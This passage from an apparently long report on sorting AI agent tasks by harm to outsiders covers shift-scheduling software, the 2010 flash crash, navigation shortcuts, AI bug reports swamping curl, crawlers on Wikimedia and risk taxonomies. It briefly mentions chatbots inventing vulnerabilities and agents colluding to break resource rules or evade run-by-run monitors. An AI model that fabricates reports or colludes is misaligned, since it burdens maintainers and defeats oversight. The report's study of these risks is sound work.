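- extra staff in 13 stores where sales data suggested they would pay for themselves.

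Schedules became only slightly steadier. Under the new practices, 41 per cent of shifts started or ended at least 15 minutes away from the published time, compared with 46 per cent without them. Even so, sales per hour of labour rose by 5.1 per cent, according to the peer-reviewed article *Doing Well by Doing Good*, as sales rose by 3.3 per cent and labour fell by 1.8 per cent. The 2018 report had given a 7 per cent increase in median sales, and press coverage repeated that figure.

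Staff also benefited, though less clearly. *Stable Scheduling Study Health Outcomes Report* (Williams, Lambert and colleagues, 2019) found that self-rated sleep quality improved by 6 to 8 per cent. The evidence on stress and financial insecurity was mixed, perhaps because schedules had changed so little.

Gap therefore didn't need all of the instability to make its profits. Unlike the factory in the river pollution example, Gap seems to have been making less profit than it could. Williams and colleagues attribute this to costs that scheduling algorithms leave out, such as losing experienced staff, misplacing stock and using up managers' time. One manager's weekly scheduling time fell from three or four hours to an hour and a half.

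The trial does not show that Gap could have removed all the instability at no cost. The extra staff may account for part of the rise in sales. Control stores had also adopted two weeks' notice and dropped on-call shifts, so the comparison cannot measure what those two changes cost. Some of the gain also came from paying staff for fewer hours. In the second quarter of 2016, staff in treatment stores worked 90 minutes a week less than those in control stores, although about half of part-timers in both groups wanted more hours.

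Despite the result, Gap cut the notice period from two weeks to ten days when the trial ended, and HuffPost's *Steady Hours Boost Retail Worker Productivity And Sales, Study Finds* reported that the company had not committed to stable scheduling. The accounts show payroll savings every week but don't record the sale lost when a customer leaves because nobody could find the right size.

Retailers may now find some of these costs easier to see. Gallino and Apaolaza (2026), in *The Solution to Service-Worker Churn*, analysed 280 million shifts at 20 retail chains and found that staff turnover depends on predictability, managers' flexibility, fairness and local conditions. They recommend using scheduling records to find which problems, such as short rests or uneven notice, best predict departures at each site.

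### What scheduling laws changed

Seattle's Secure Scheduling ordinance, which took effect in 2017, requires large retail and food companies to give two weeks' notice of work schedules, and to pay extra for late changes and for shifts less than ten hours apart. Harknett, Schneider and Irwin (2021), in *Improving health and economic security by reducing work schedule uncertainty*, compared changes among covered workers in Seattle with changes among workers at the same companies in 24 other metropolitan areas. They surveyed 754 Seattle workers before the law and 441 in its second year.

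*Fair Workweek laws in the US* (Schneider, Harknett and Arbelaez, 2026) applied a similar method to laws in Seattle, Oregon, New York City, Chicago and Philadelphia, using surveys of 87,123 workers between 2017 and 2023. The table shows how much each practice changed relative to places without such a law.

| Practice | Seattle, second year (Harknett and colleagues) | Average of five laws (Schneider and colleagues) |
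|---|---|---|
| At least two weeks' notice | +11 points | +13 points |
| Late changes to shifts | −13 points (unpaid changes only) | −6 points |
| Closing, then opening | −6 points, not significant | −8 points |
| On-call shifts | −7 points, not significant | −1 point, not significant |
| Cancelled shifts | −3 points (unpaid only), not significant | −3 points, not significant |

In Seattle the share of workers who slept well rose by 11 percentage points, and the share with at least one material hardship, such as going short of food or struggling to pay bills, fell by 10. Psychological distress did not change significantly, although it was strongly linked to schedules in the national survey. Other features of bad jobs or difficult lives may partly explain that link.

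Harknett and colleagues also projected that removing all six kinds of unpredictability they measured would raise the share of workers who sleep well from 31 to 80 per cent. This projection is much less certain than the effect of the law. The law removed only half of one kind on average, so the projection assumes that the same relationship holds for a change about six times as large. The Seattle study also had no data on trends before 2017, and the estimated effects were smaller when they compared Seattle workers with those just outside the city.

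Across the five laws, the improvements did not lead employers to cut wages, benefits or hours. But the laws did not clearly affect on-call or cancelled shifts, the practices that most directly shift the risk of a slow day to workers. Enforcement may explain some of the laws' weakness. In New York City, which has won the largest settlements, notice improved by 25 points, compared with about 5 in Philadelphia.

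Schneider and colleagues cite two less favourable studies. In one, based on interviews, researchers judged Oregon's law broadly ineffective. In the other, Yelowitz found more involuntary part-time work under four of the laws, but Schneider and colleagues object that Yelowitz could not accurately tell which workers the laws covered.

### Software, managers and labour budgets

Software companies can reply that employers cause these harms. In a blog post by Zipline, a retail software company, the president of a workforce-management consultancy argues that the retailer is responsible for how it configures the software.

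Much of the Gap evidence supports this. Changes in customer traffic explained only 30 per cent of the weekly variation in stores' payroll hours, and managers blamed headquarters for much of the rest. One manager had expected a delivery of 250 boxes and received 11. Another had to add 100 to 150 hours on four days' notice because company leaders were visiting. Managers who exceeded their budget of hours risked an email to the whole district with their store highlighted in red. None of the worker surveys compared shops that used scheduling software with shops where a manager wrote the rota by hand, so they measure the effects of scheduling practices rather than of the software.

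The software still made some practices easier than others. Gap's system had no simple way to copy a good schedule from one week to the next, so a manager who wanted regular shifts had to override it by hand. When Gap changed the program so that managers could not enter on-call shifts, the practice ended immediately. The five laws, which rely on employers to comply, had no measurable effect on the practice. The comparison is loose because Gap wanted the change and many employers covered by the laws may not have, but it suggests that a developer could have prevented some of the harm.

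Headquarters probably caused more of the changes made after managers published a schedule, while the software and the labour budget better explain why schedules differed so much from week to week. A developer has much more control over the software than over a retailer's deliveries or budgets.

Gap's experience also weakens the argument that the hypothetical firm's rota agent is low-risk because a manager reads each draft. Gap's managers read their drafts too, and many edited them. At another retailer, managers edited 70 per cent of schedules. A manager can catch a shift with nobody on the till, but can do little for staff who need steadier hours if the budget changes every week.

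### Southwest Airlines in December 2022

A winter storm forced airlines across the United States to cancel thousands of flights just before Christmas 2022. Most airlines recovered fairly quickly, but Southwest cancelled 16,900 flights over 11 days and stranded more than two million passengers, according to ch-aviation. Its crews and aircraft were in the wrong places, and it could not reassign crews fast enough to restart the network.

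Such a breakdown can outlast the weather. Suppose a storm disrupts 300 crew assignments an hour and the airline can repair 200. After ten hours, 1,000 crews are waiting for new instructions. Schedulers must also redo some repairs because the flight has since been cancelled or a pilot has run out of legal working hours, so the backlog can keep growing after the storm ends.

The U.S. Department of Transportation's *DOT Penalizes Southwest Airlines $140 Million for 2022 Holiday Meltdown* (2023) describes the penalty as 30 times larger than any previous one by the department and reports over $600 million returned to passengers. Southwest settled without accepting the findings.

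The $140 million penalty was for slow refunds, poor customer service and late flight notifications, not for the scheduling failure itself. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Consent Order* (2025) lists the original division as $35 million in cash, $72 million that Southwest could offset by issuing $90 million in vouchers to future passengers, and $33 million in credit for loyalty points it had already given out. The order then replaced the last $11 million of the cash with credit for improved punctuality and a $112.4 million investment in operations, including tools for getting crews and aircraft back into position. Southwest therefore paid the Treasury $24 million in cash.

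Southwest's scheduling collapse looks like a conventional risk. It had a start date, anyone could count the cancelled flights, and both the airline and its passengers lost money. A company that rates tasks by the damage from one failure would notice crew scheduling but would probably overlook retail rotas, although EU law classes some systems that allocate work as high-risk. A rota that gives a parent two days' notice may even look like a success to the retailer, because payroll has gone down.

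### What the vendors could have known

For crew scheduling, the most useful facts were how many assignments the system could repair in an hour, the largest disruption anyone had tested it on, and what schedulers would do if it fell behind. A vendor could supply the hourly repair rate, and the airline could supply records of past storms. Replaying a bad storm with twice as many cancellations would have shown whether the system could clear the backlog, without anyone needing to predict the date of the next storm.

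The vendor of a retail scheduling system had most of the information it needed to predict its effects on workers in the design. It knew that the program matched hours to forecast sales, whether it penalized changes to a worker's hours, and whether managers could enter on-call shifts or save a regular pattern. With a retailer's past sales and staff records, the vendor could have generated a year of schedules before release and counted the short rests between shifts and the changes in weekly hours.

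One useful measure is the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of a worker's weekly hours divided by their average. At Gap it averaged 0.71. For someone who works 18 hours a week on average, that means a standard deviation of about 13 hours, so weeks of 5 or 31 hours would both be fairly ordinary. A vendor can tell without a health survey that this would make it difficult to budget or book childcare.

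The sociologist Susan Lambert, who later helped to lead the Gap trial, had also described the mechanism in a 2008 article on how employers transfer risk to hourly workers. Vendors had no estimate of the size of the harm, since the large surveys of sleep and distress came a decade later. They also could not be sure how tightly each retailer would set its labour budget. They had enough information to flag the task for investigation, but not to say how much sleep or income workers would lose.

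Forty-nine per cent of Gap's part-timers had a second job, and managers who asked staff to stay late sometimes found that those workers were due at their other job. If both employers change shifts at short notice, each change can disrupt the other employer's schedule as well as the worker's week. A vendor with many retail customers could have anticipated this further problem more easily than any one shop.

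## Trading, navigation and filing tools that crowd shared resources

Two employers' shift-scheduling programs can disrupt each other when they schedule the same worker. Other routine tools use resources that thousands of strangers share, such as the buyers in a futures market, a residential street or the time of people who read bug reports. Anyone sorting such tasks needs to know how much use makes them harmful, and whether the deployer could find that out beforehand.

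### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices, already down because of fears about European government debt, fell another 5 to 6 per cent in a few minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The Dow Jones index dropped by nearly 1,000 points, briefly erasing about $1 trillion in market value, according to CNNMoney (2010).

MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces an edited summary of the joint report by the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. The report begins with a mutual fund company, later identified as Waddell & Reed, that set out to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge its shareholdings. An E-Mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies.

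The company used a program that aimed to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. Volume includes trades between traders who don't want to keep the contracts, so the program could sell faster without any new buyers, even though limiting the seller to a small share of the market looks cautious. For example, if 20,000 contracts trade in one minute, the program sells 1,800 in the next. If traders then pass the same contracts back and forth until volume reaches 40,000, the program sells 3,600.

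According to the regulators, something similar happened that afternoon:

1. The program started at 2:32 p.m. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, were probably among the first buyers. They built up a holding of about 3,300 contracts.
2. These firms rarely hold more than three or four thousand. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000, competing with the mutual fund company for the same buyers.
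3. Heavy trading pushed up volume, so the program sold faster. The price fell by about 3 per cent in four minutes.
4. Other traders bought the cheap contracts and sold the matching shares, which carried the fall into the stock market.
5. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, mostly by passing them among themselves, and added only about 200 to their holdings. The price dropped by a further 1.7 per cent.

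At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds. Buyers returned and the price recovered, even though the program kept selling until about 2:51.

Trading in individual shares broke down next, because many firms' systems had paused or withdrawn from the market when prices moved too fast. More than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60 per cent away from those of a few minutes earlier, some at a penny a share. The exchanges cancelled these trades, but if a small investor's automatic "sell if it falls" order went through at half the earlier price, the sale stood.

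The shared resource was the pool of waiting buy orders. In E-Minis it had shrunk from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion by 2:30, so the company's order was about two-thirds the size of the morning's pool but one and a half times the afternoon's. Because new buyers refill the pool, the danger depends on how fast a seller uses up buy orders compared with how fast new ones arrive, not on a fixed ratio. For an earlier sale of similar size, the same company had combined manual trading with programs that took account of price and time as well as volume, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell. A label for "selling 75,000 contracts" would have covered both that sale and the one on 6 May, which took 20 minutes.

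Not everyone accepts that this order caused the crash. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission itself later alleged that Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, had contributed by "spoofing", or placing large sell orders to mislead other traders, with no intention of completing them. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, tested this with records of every E-Mini order, timed to the millisecond, and found that orders as far from the current price as Sarao's had almost no effect on later prices. They conclude that Sarao was very unlikely to have caused the crash, and that the regulators' original account fits the data.

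They also found that reports of some trades reached the market later and later as prices fell. The recovery began just after the delay reached 90 seconds and the data feed started to mark these trades as late. Traders may have pulled out because they were seeing old prices, or the delay may only have been a result of frantic trading.

Menkveld (2017) puts more weight on the links between markets. Normally, traders who buy in one market and resell in another connect a large seller to buyers in other markets. If they stop, the seller can reach only local buyers, and an unusual price gap between markets could serve as a warning. High-frequency traders have also been blamed, though the regulators' account is that they contributed to the fall but didn't start it. Simulations cited in *Heterogenous criticality in high frequency finance* (2021) suggest that the combination of a large order and many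 high-frequency traders matters, since reducing either one made the fall much smaller.

Aldrich and colleagues argue that even if Sarao's orders did set off the crash, nobody in the market could have foreseen it. That defence is weaker for the mutual fund company, whose sale produced the largest one-day change in any trader's E-Mini position that year. The company knew enough to reject a rule based on volume alone, and it could have set its program to slow down when the price fell. But it could not have predicted a crash at 2:45, because it had no access to other firms' programs or to the limits on their holdings.

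### Navigation apps and residential streets

Game theorists call it selfish routing when each driver takes the route that is fastest for them. This can slow everyone down, including the people who follow a navigation app.

Suppose 1,000 drivers commute from a suburb to a city centre. Half cross a narrow bridge and then follow one stretch of a ring road. The others follow a different stretch of the ring road and then go through a tunnel. Each stretch of ring road takes 25 minutes, however many drivers use it. The bridge and the tunnel each take one minute for every 50 drivers using them, so with 500 drivers on each, every journey takes 10 + 25 = 35 minutes.

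A residential street connects the far end of the bridge to the tunnel entrance in two minutes, and only drivers with a navigation app know about it. The first to try it needs just 10 + 2 + 10 = 22 minutes. However, anyone who takes the shortcut passes through both bottlenecks instead of one. If *n* drivers follow the app, half of them from each route, the bridge and the tunnel each carry 500 + *n*/2 drivers. The journey times in minutes are then

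app user: 22 + *n*/50

other driver: 35 + *n*/100

| Drivers using the app | App user's journey | Other driver's journey | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 35 | 35 |
| 150 | 25 | 36.5 | 34.8 |
| 300 | 28 | 38 | 35 |
| 600 | 34 | 41 | 36.8 |
| 1,000 | 42 | – | 42 |

The average journey time falls as more drivers take the shortcut, up to 150 drivers. Beyond 300, the average is worse than if nobody had known about the street. Yet no driver has a reason to give it up, because when all 1,000 use it, one who goes back to an old route needs 45 minutes instead of 42. Mathematicians call this result Braess's paradox.

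Drivers without the app lose time from the start, and residents of the street get up to 1,000 extra cars a day. As with the petrol software, a small trial would not have shown the harm, because with 100 app users the average journey gets shorter and each user saves several minutes.

Closing the street would bring every journey back to 35 minutes. In January 2018, Leonia, a New Jersey borough near the George Washington Bridge, closed about 60 side streets to non-residents at rush hour after apps had begun to send commuters through them. A state court struck down the restrictions later that year.

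Research on whole road networks is consistent with the example, although most of it is theoretical. *Potential detrimental effects of real-time route recommendations in traffic networks* (2023) cites several models that link widespread use of navigation apps to less efficient traffic overall. *Routing Games over Time with FIFO policy* (2017) models drivers who recalculate the fastest route at every junction, using congestion data from a moment earlier. It defines the "price of GPS" as the highest total cost such drivers can cause, divided by the lowest total cost that coordination could achieve. In the worst networks, this ratio grows at least in proportion to the number of junctions plus the number of drivers. In one network, built for the proof, drivers can circle forever.

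Worst cases are a poor guide to an ordinary town. In the example, the average journey when everyone uses the app is only about 1.2 times the best achievable average. Researchers have since given AI agents a similar choice in a two-road experiment.

For navigation tools, the shared resources are road space and the quiet and safety of the street. A navigation company has the map, live traffic speeds and a count of its own users, so it could roughly estimate how many drivers can take a shortcut before the average journey gets longer, though it would know less about people using rival apps. Any extra traffic harms residents, because each car adds a little noise and danger.

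### Job applications and bug reports

Software that fills in forms can use up the time of the people who read them. Suppose 100 people are looking for work and there are 20 vacancies, each with a different employer. If each person applies for five jobs, an employer receives 25 applications on average. If agents apply for all 20 jobs on everyone's behalf, each employer receives 100. At five minutes per application, the reading for one vacancy grows from about two hours to more than eight. There are still only 20 jobs, so the average applicant's chances haven't changed. Some people might be matched to a better job, but only if employers can still read the applications carefully. The harm starts when employers begin to skim or discard applications. A company that sells such an agent knows how many applications its customers send, but it would have to ask employers how many they can read.

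The curl project has published much more detailed evidence about a similar problem. curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet, with perhaps thirty billion installations in phones, cars, televisions and other devices. *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, by curl's founder Daniel Stenberg (2025), explains how the project handled reports of security flaws. A team of seven received three or four reports a week, and each could take from hours to several days to assess.

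At that time the main problem was invalid reports. The project had paid for valid ones since 2019, and this bounty had led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. Then people began reporting flaws that chatbots had made up. The share of reports that described real vulnerabilities fell from over 15 per cent to below 5 per cent in 2025.

Stenberg tried to filter the reports. According to LWN, a news site about free software, a form asking about AI use worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting to it, and anyone the project banned could return with a new account. ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions forced an open source project* reported that seven submissions arrived within sixteen hours in January 2026. The project ended the bounty on January 31.

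The made-up reports largely disappeared in the spring, but the workload grew. By April, according to *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), the share of reports that were confirmed vulnerabilities had recovered to 15 or 16 per cent, and the number of reports had roughly doubled from 2025. In May, Stenberg's post *The pressure* put the rate at more than one report a day. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*, described a run of days with about ten reports each.

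If each report takes one person a full day, seven people who did nothing else could clear 35 in a five-day week. The three or four reports a week in September 2025 would take up about a tenth of that time, but ten a day for seven days would be 70 reports, twice what the team could handle.

A test of accuracy would have missed this burden, because the tools became more accurate as it grew. Better reports can add to maintainers' work because they take longer to process and rarely contain a fix, as Stenberg notes in slides from October 2026, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*. People running the same tools also find the same flaws, so maintainers receive duplicates.

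Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, rejects ignoring reports made with AI, because most of them are accurate and leaving a real flaw in place would expose curl's users. Attackers can run the same tools. The reports therefore have both good and bad external effects: they make the software safer for billions of people, but they overload a handful of maintainers.

But many of the reports bring little benefit. In May, Stenberg wrote that the most recent high-severity flaw in curl dated from October 2023. Newer reports often involve odd combinations of settings that no real application is likely to use.

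The project accepted no vulnerability reports for all of July 2026 to see what would happen. *What the bliss taught us* (2026) describes the relief among maintainers, who finally had time to review other people's changes and improve the documentation. No emergency came up, but according to the post it was too early to know whether attackers had benefited.

The relief did not last. From 26 October the project required people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, so that more volunteers could help. Stenberg (2026) acknowledges in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit those flaws, which shifts part of the burden from the maintainers to curl's users. The project also limited each contributor to two open code changes at a time, after a steep rise in AI-assisted changes. Stenberg suspected that some contributors did not understand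 what their agents had produced.

The curl project had signed up for Anthropic's OSS-Scanner, a service that searches open-source code for flaws. On 5 November it received a single email listing 45 supposed vulnerabilities, about three months of reports at the September 2025 rate. According to *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026), the team confirmed five as vulnerabilities, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and dismissed four. One of the dismissed reports had the issue backwards, and its suggested fix would have created the flaw it warned about. Stenberg thought other people would probably have found and reported the same problems anyway.

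A company about to release a bug-finding agent could have estimated how many reports curl's maintainers could handle, because Stenberg had published the size of the team and its workload. But the company could not have controlled the total number of reports, because they came from many people using different tools.

### Crawlers on Wikimedia's servers

The Wikimedia Foundation runs Wikipedia and Wikimedia Commons, a library of 144 million free images, videos and other files. Automated programs called crawlers copy this material, often to train AI models. Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto (2025) report in *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* that the bandwidth used to download media files had grown by 50 per cent since January 2024, largely because of crawlers.

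A crawler's visit usually costs more to serve than a reader's. Wikimedia keeps copies of popular pages in data centres near its readers around the world. Readers tend to want the same pages, so a nearby copy is often available. Crawlers also request obscure pages, which may have to come from a core data centre. Bots accounted for about 35 per cent of page views but at least 65 per cent of the most expensive traffic, which implies that a bot's page view generated roughly three and a half times as much expensive traffic as a person's.

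The extra load became visible when Jimmy Carter died in December 2024. Many people watched a 90-minute video of his 1980 debate with Ronald Reagan, and Wikimedia's network traffic doubled. Some of its connections filled up for about an hour, and pages loaded slowly for some users.

Mueller and colleagues say a surge like this should not have caused trouble, but crawlers had used up much of the spare capacity. Suppose a connection normally carries 100 units of traffic and can carry up to 220. A surge that adds 100 units fits. If crawlers raise the normal level to 150, the same surge brings the total to 250 and the connection jams. Before the surge, the crawlers would have seemed harmless because 150 units still fit.

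Wikimedia may be partly responsible. A contributor to *The Signpost*, Wikipedia's community newspaper, pointed out in a comment on its article that Wikimedia had not offered a bulk download of Commons files for over a decade, so even a considerate developer had no better way to get them. Mueller replied that crawlers also take material that Wikimedia does offer in bulk, probably because their operators prefer one tool that works on every website.

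Wikimedia's rules for crawlers, updated in April 2025, limit each crawler to two media requests at a time and less than 25 megabits per second. Developers can look up these limits before they release a crawler. But if the average Commons file is 4 megabytes, copying the whole collection at that speed would take nearly six years, which gives developers a reason to break the speed limit.

Even if every crawler complied, the limit would not cap total traffic. A thousand crawlers at full speed would together use 25 gigabits per second, and the developer of one cannot know how many others are running. Wikimedia does not always know either, since it often cannot trace a crawler to its owner or even tell it from a person. Computing's *Wikipedia reports traffic drop, blames AI search and social media* describes a surge of apparent readers from Brazil in May 2025 that turned out to be bots.

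## Choosing what to classify and under which categories of harm

Anyone who sorts agent tasks in advance has to decide what each label applies to and which harms it covers, and neither choice is obvious. For example, a label for "copying images from Wikimedia" could mean one download, the task in general, one company's crawler, or that crawler when hundreds of others are running. A single download would barely affect Wikimedia, but hundreds of crawlers could overload its connections.

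### One price change, one task or one town

The hypothetical firm's hotel-pricing agent could carry a label at any of four levels.

| Unit | Example | What an assessor can consider | What the assessor would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Raising Friday's price for a double room from 110 to 120 | Typing errors, permissions, whether a clerk can undo the change | Whether 120 is a competitive price |
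| Task | Setting nightly hotel prices | What the agent maximises and which data it reads | Where it runs and who competes there |
| Task in a deployment | Setting prices for one hotel in a seaside town with eight hotels | Local competition, the hotel's settings, a clerk's review | What the other seven hotels use |
| Task at an adoption share | The same job when similar agents price five of the eight hotels | Whether the agents mostly respond to each other | How fast the share will change |

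Single actions are the easiest to check, and OpenAI's guide rates tools roughly by individual action. But a hotel might charge 120 because of a festival or because competition is weak, and the record of the price change would look the same either way.

The task is the most convenient unit for a company to classify when it plans a release. The company knows what its agent maximises and which data it reads before it has any customers. Classifying 40 tasks takes 40 labels, whereas rating each task in 25 towns and at four levels of adoption would take 4,000.

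A single label has to cover very different deployments. Suppose the agent runs in 100 towns and sets the prices of more than half the hotel rooms in five of them. A label based on the typical town will be wrong for guests in those five, just as a trial at one German petrol station would have missed what happened once its neighbour adopted the software too. A label based on the worst town avoids that mistake, but it would needlessly delay the first hotel to use the agent in a city with two hundred hotels. It would also make the labels useless for telling tasks apart, because nearly any task, even sending polite emails, does harm if enough agents perform it.

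A task can be labelled on its own only if no likely change in where the agent runs, or in how many organisations use it, would alter the label. Deleting test databases that hold no customer data meets this condition. Drafting rotas does not, because staff at a shop that fixes shifts two weeks ahead fare better than staff at one that changes them daily. The number of other shops using the agent matters much less for rotas. For pricing, the label depends on both where the agent runs and the share of organisations using it.

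A workable compromise is to start with tasks and split a task only where its label would change. If 30 of the firm's 40 tasks need one label each, six need three labels for different kinds of customer, and four need three labels at each of two levels of adoption, the total is 30 + 18 + 24 = 72 labels. The firm can write these without predicting adoption by stating in advance, for example, that hotel pricing is low-risk below a certain share of a town's rooms and needs a review above it. Choosing that threshold takes evidence, and the actual share is hard to measure when rival products do the same job.

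### How the MIT taxonomies work

A risk taxonomy is a list of kinds of harm that helps an assessor avoid overlooking any. The AI Risk Repository, a project based at MIT, combines many such lists. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024, *The AI Risk Repository*) found existing classifications by searching academic databases, consulting experts and following citations, then copied out each risk as its source presented it. An updated version of the paper covers 1,612 risks from 65 documents. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* gives a current total of over 1,700 risks from 74 documents.

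The researchers sorted the risks into the existing classification that fitted best. When a risk did not fit, they changed the categories and tried again. They ended up with two taxonomies because some documents grouped risks by cause and others by the resulting hazard or harm, and a broad cause such as "diffusion of responsibility" did not correspond to any one narrower category.

The causal taxonomy records whether a human or an AI system caused the risk, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether the risk arose before or after deployment, with an "other" option for each. "Intentional" covers any expected outcome of pursuing a goal. If a retailer buys a rota agent knowing that it will produce short, late shifts, those shifts would be "intentional", even if the retailer wishes its staff no harm. A rise in hotel prices that nobody expected would be "unintentional".

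The classification has no field for the number of agents involved. Its "post-deployment" category, which covers 62 per cent of the 1,612 risks, therefore includes both the agent's first night at one hotel and the year when half the town's hotels sign up.

The domain taxonomy has 24 subdomains in seven domains: discrimination and toxicity; privacy and security; misinformation; malicious actors; human-computer interaction; socioeconomic and environmental harm; and AI system safety, failures and limitations. Shop rotas fit under "increased inequality and decline in employment quality". Hotel pricing is harder to place. The "multi-agent risks" subdomain mentions collusion, which is how the harm comes about, not what guests lose. "Power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits" is closer to the loss, but it mainly concerns the people who own or control powerful AI. Several other subdomains,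 such as competitive dynamics and lack of transparency, also describe conditions that can lead to harm. An assessor using this list should record what people lose separately from how they lose it.

### Lists of harms to society

*A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk et al., 2024) covers only harms large enough to affect whole societies or economies. Uuk and colleagues found 1,781 documents, kept 86, and sorted the risks into 13 categories: control, democracy, discrimination, economy, environment, fundamental rights, governance, harms to non-humans, information, irreversible change, power, security and warfare. The taxonomy is a first version based on a rapid review, and it does not assess how plausible each risk is.

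Higher prices in one seaside town would be too small to count. Rent-setting software used across a country might qualify, but it would fall under "economy" along with job losses, labour exploitation and financial instability, which need quite different precautions.

The same paper's list of 50 *sources* of risk is more useful for sorting tasks because a deployer can check several of them before release. They include "algorithmic monoculture" (the dominance of particular models), centralised platforms, high-speed operation and the ability to trade. Uuk and colleagues also observe that systemic risks usually build up gradually, like climate change and other economic externalities, so an assessor who waits for a sudden incident may act too late.

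OpenAI had published a shorter list for agents in 2023. Shavit and colleagues named four indirect impacts that arise when people use many AI systems at once:

- **Adoption races.** A software company that suspects its rival of using unsupervised coding agents may feel forced to do the same. Both end up with insecure code, although each would have preferred to go slower.
- **Labour displacement and uneven adoption.** Some workers lose their jobs or become easier to replace, and people without the skills or technology to use agents fall behind.
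- **Shifts between attack and defence.** Security staff can keep up with attacks partly because there are only so many human attackers. Agents could remove that limit.
- **Correlated failures.** Systems built with similar data or algorithms can go wrong in the same way at the same time.

The curl project's experience resembles the shift between attack and defence, although most of the people reporting bugs meant to help. Its maintainers could cope as long as each report took effort to write. None of the four impacts covers agents that all work as intended but together keep prices high, even though the first results on German petrol stations had been available since 2020.

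*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) sorts risks by accountability. One of its six types is harm for which no single institution is mainly responsible, and it gives the 2010 flash crash as an example. A deployer who uses this type would list a harm even if nobody can say whose agent caused it.

### Gaps in laws and official guidance

A company might instead take its list of harms from laws and standards, reasoning that regulators care about these harms. That list would probably miss hotel pricing. MIT researchers used a language model to rate about 1,000 governance documents, including laws, regulations and standards, against the 24 subdomains. The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that the fewest documents covered AI welfare and rights, multi-agent risks, the economic and cultural devaluation of human effort, power centralisation, and environmental harm. Security flaws, governance failure, unreliable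 systems, privacy and lack of transparency received the most coverage.

These rankings are rough. Most of the documents come from the United States, and many are only proposals. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* reports that researchers chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 after a pilot comparing five models with six human reviewers on just six documents. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *The MIT AI Governance Map*, which uses the collection as it stood on 23 March 2026, says a systematic validation study is still under way.

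The model also tended to overstate coverage in documents that used governance language, which may have raised governance failure in the ranking. That bias is less likely to explain why multi-agent risks ranked low. Researchers had also neglected these risks. Only 5 per cent of the documents that Slattery and colleagues reviewed, or about three of the 65, discussed them.

### Harm that must show up in one run

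The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory designed two taxonomies specifically for agents. *AgentDoG* (2026) introduced a model that reviews a trajectory, the full record of one agent's run, and sorts any harm into ten categories. *AgentDoG2* (2026) added an eleventh, for breaches of legal and audit obligations. Some categories sound well suited to effects on outsiders, such as "Info-Ecosystem & Societal Harm", "Public Service & Resource Harm" and "Fairness, Equity, and Allocative Harm".

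The rules for applying them are much narrower. In AgentDoG2, annotators first decide whether a run was safe, and a safe run gets no harm label. An unsafe run gets a harm label only if the record contains evidence of the consequence. Financial harm must result from "unauthorized or out-of-contract actions", so an authorised normal purchase does not count. Fairness harm excludes rankings that follow the rules, as well as differences between groups when there is no baseline for who was eligible.

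This strictness makes sense for a monitor that is given one run at a time, because annotators would otherwise have to guess what happened after the run. It also seems to make the labels consistent, since three annotators who audited 1,000 runs corrected the harm label in only 42.

But it excludes harm that appears only in aggregate. If a hotel's agent raises a price to 120 within its authority, the run counts as safe, and so do the runs of a hundred hotels that do the same. The guests lose the difference between the price they paid and the price they would have paid if the hotels had competed independently, and no agent's log contains the competitive price.

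Sometimes no single run makes a difference. In the earlier Wikimedia example, crawlers supplied 50 of the 250 units that jammed a connection built for 220. If those 50 units had come from 500 crawlers adding 0.1 each, removing any one crawler would have left 249.9 units, still enough to jam the connection. Each download would look harmless in its log, but removing all 500 crawlers would have left 200 units, which the connection could carry.

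AgentDoG2 covers some conflicts between agents, such as one agent shutting down another team's computing job, or agents colluding to break an explicit rule about sharing resources. Those acts leave traces in a log, but two pricing agents can match each other's price cuts without ever exchanging a message.

Critch and Russell use lead in food as a comparison. The amount in any one meal may be imperceptible, but small doses can accumulate and damage people's mental health. Inspectors can test individual foods once research on accumulation has given them a limit to enforce. Similarly, checking a hotel agent's runs one at a time would never reveal whether reading rivals' private bookings raises prices. If someone showed with data from whole markets that it does, a monitor could then stop the agent from reading them.

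The documented cases of past automation are a simple test of the three lists. For each case, the table gives the closest match in each list, using that list's own definitions.

| Past case | MIT AI Risk Initiative | Uuk and colleagues | *AgentDoG2* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rents set with shared software | Multi-agent risks | Economy | None, if each run was authorised |
| Unstable shop rotas | Decline in employment quality | Economy | None, if each run was authorised |
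| Flash crash | Multi-agent risks | Economy | Possibly public resource harm, because one order was so large |
| Shortcut traffic in residential streets | No clear match | Environment, at most | None |
| Bug reports that swamp volunteers | No clear match | No clear match | None |

The MIT list works best, but a deployer should add entries for prices above the competitive level and overuse of a shared resource.

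### Effects that could help or harm

For some tasks, it is unclear whether outsiders gain or lose. In *The economics of agents*, Cowen (2026) quotes Patrick Collison, chief executive of the payments company Stripe, who asks how coupons can work if every customer's agent hunts for them. Collison also notes that people who forget to cancel subscriptions currently subsidise those who remember, and he is not sure who would gain or lose overall if agents changed such arrangements.

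Economic theory allows for both outcomes. Armstrong (2015), in *Search and Ripoff Externalities*, surveys models in which only some customers are "savvy". In one of them, savvy customers compare every seller's price and the rest buy from a seller at random. Applied to a town with two hotels, where a room costs 40 to service and every guest would pay up to 140, the model works as follows:

1. A hotel can always ignore the guests who compare prices and charge 140 to its half of the others.
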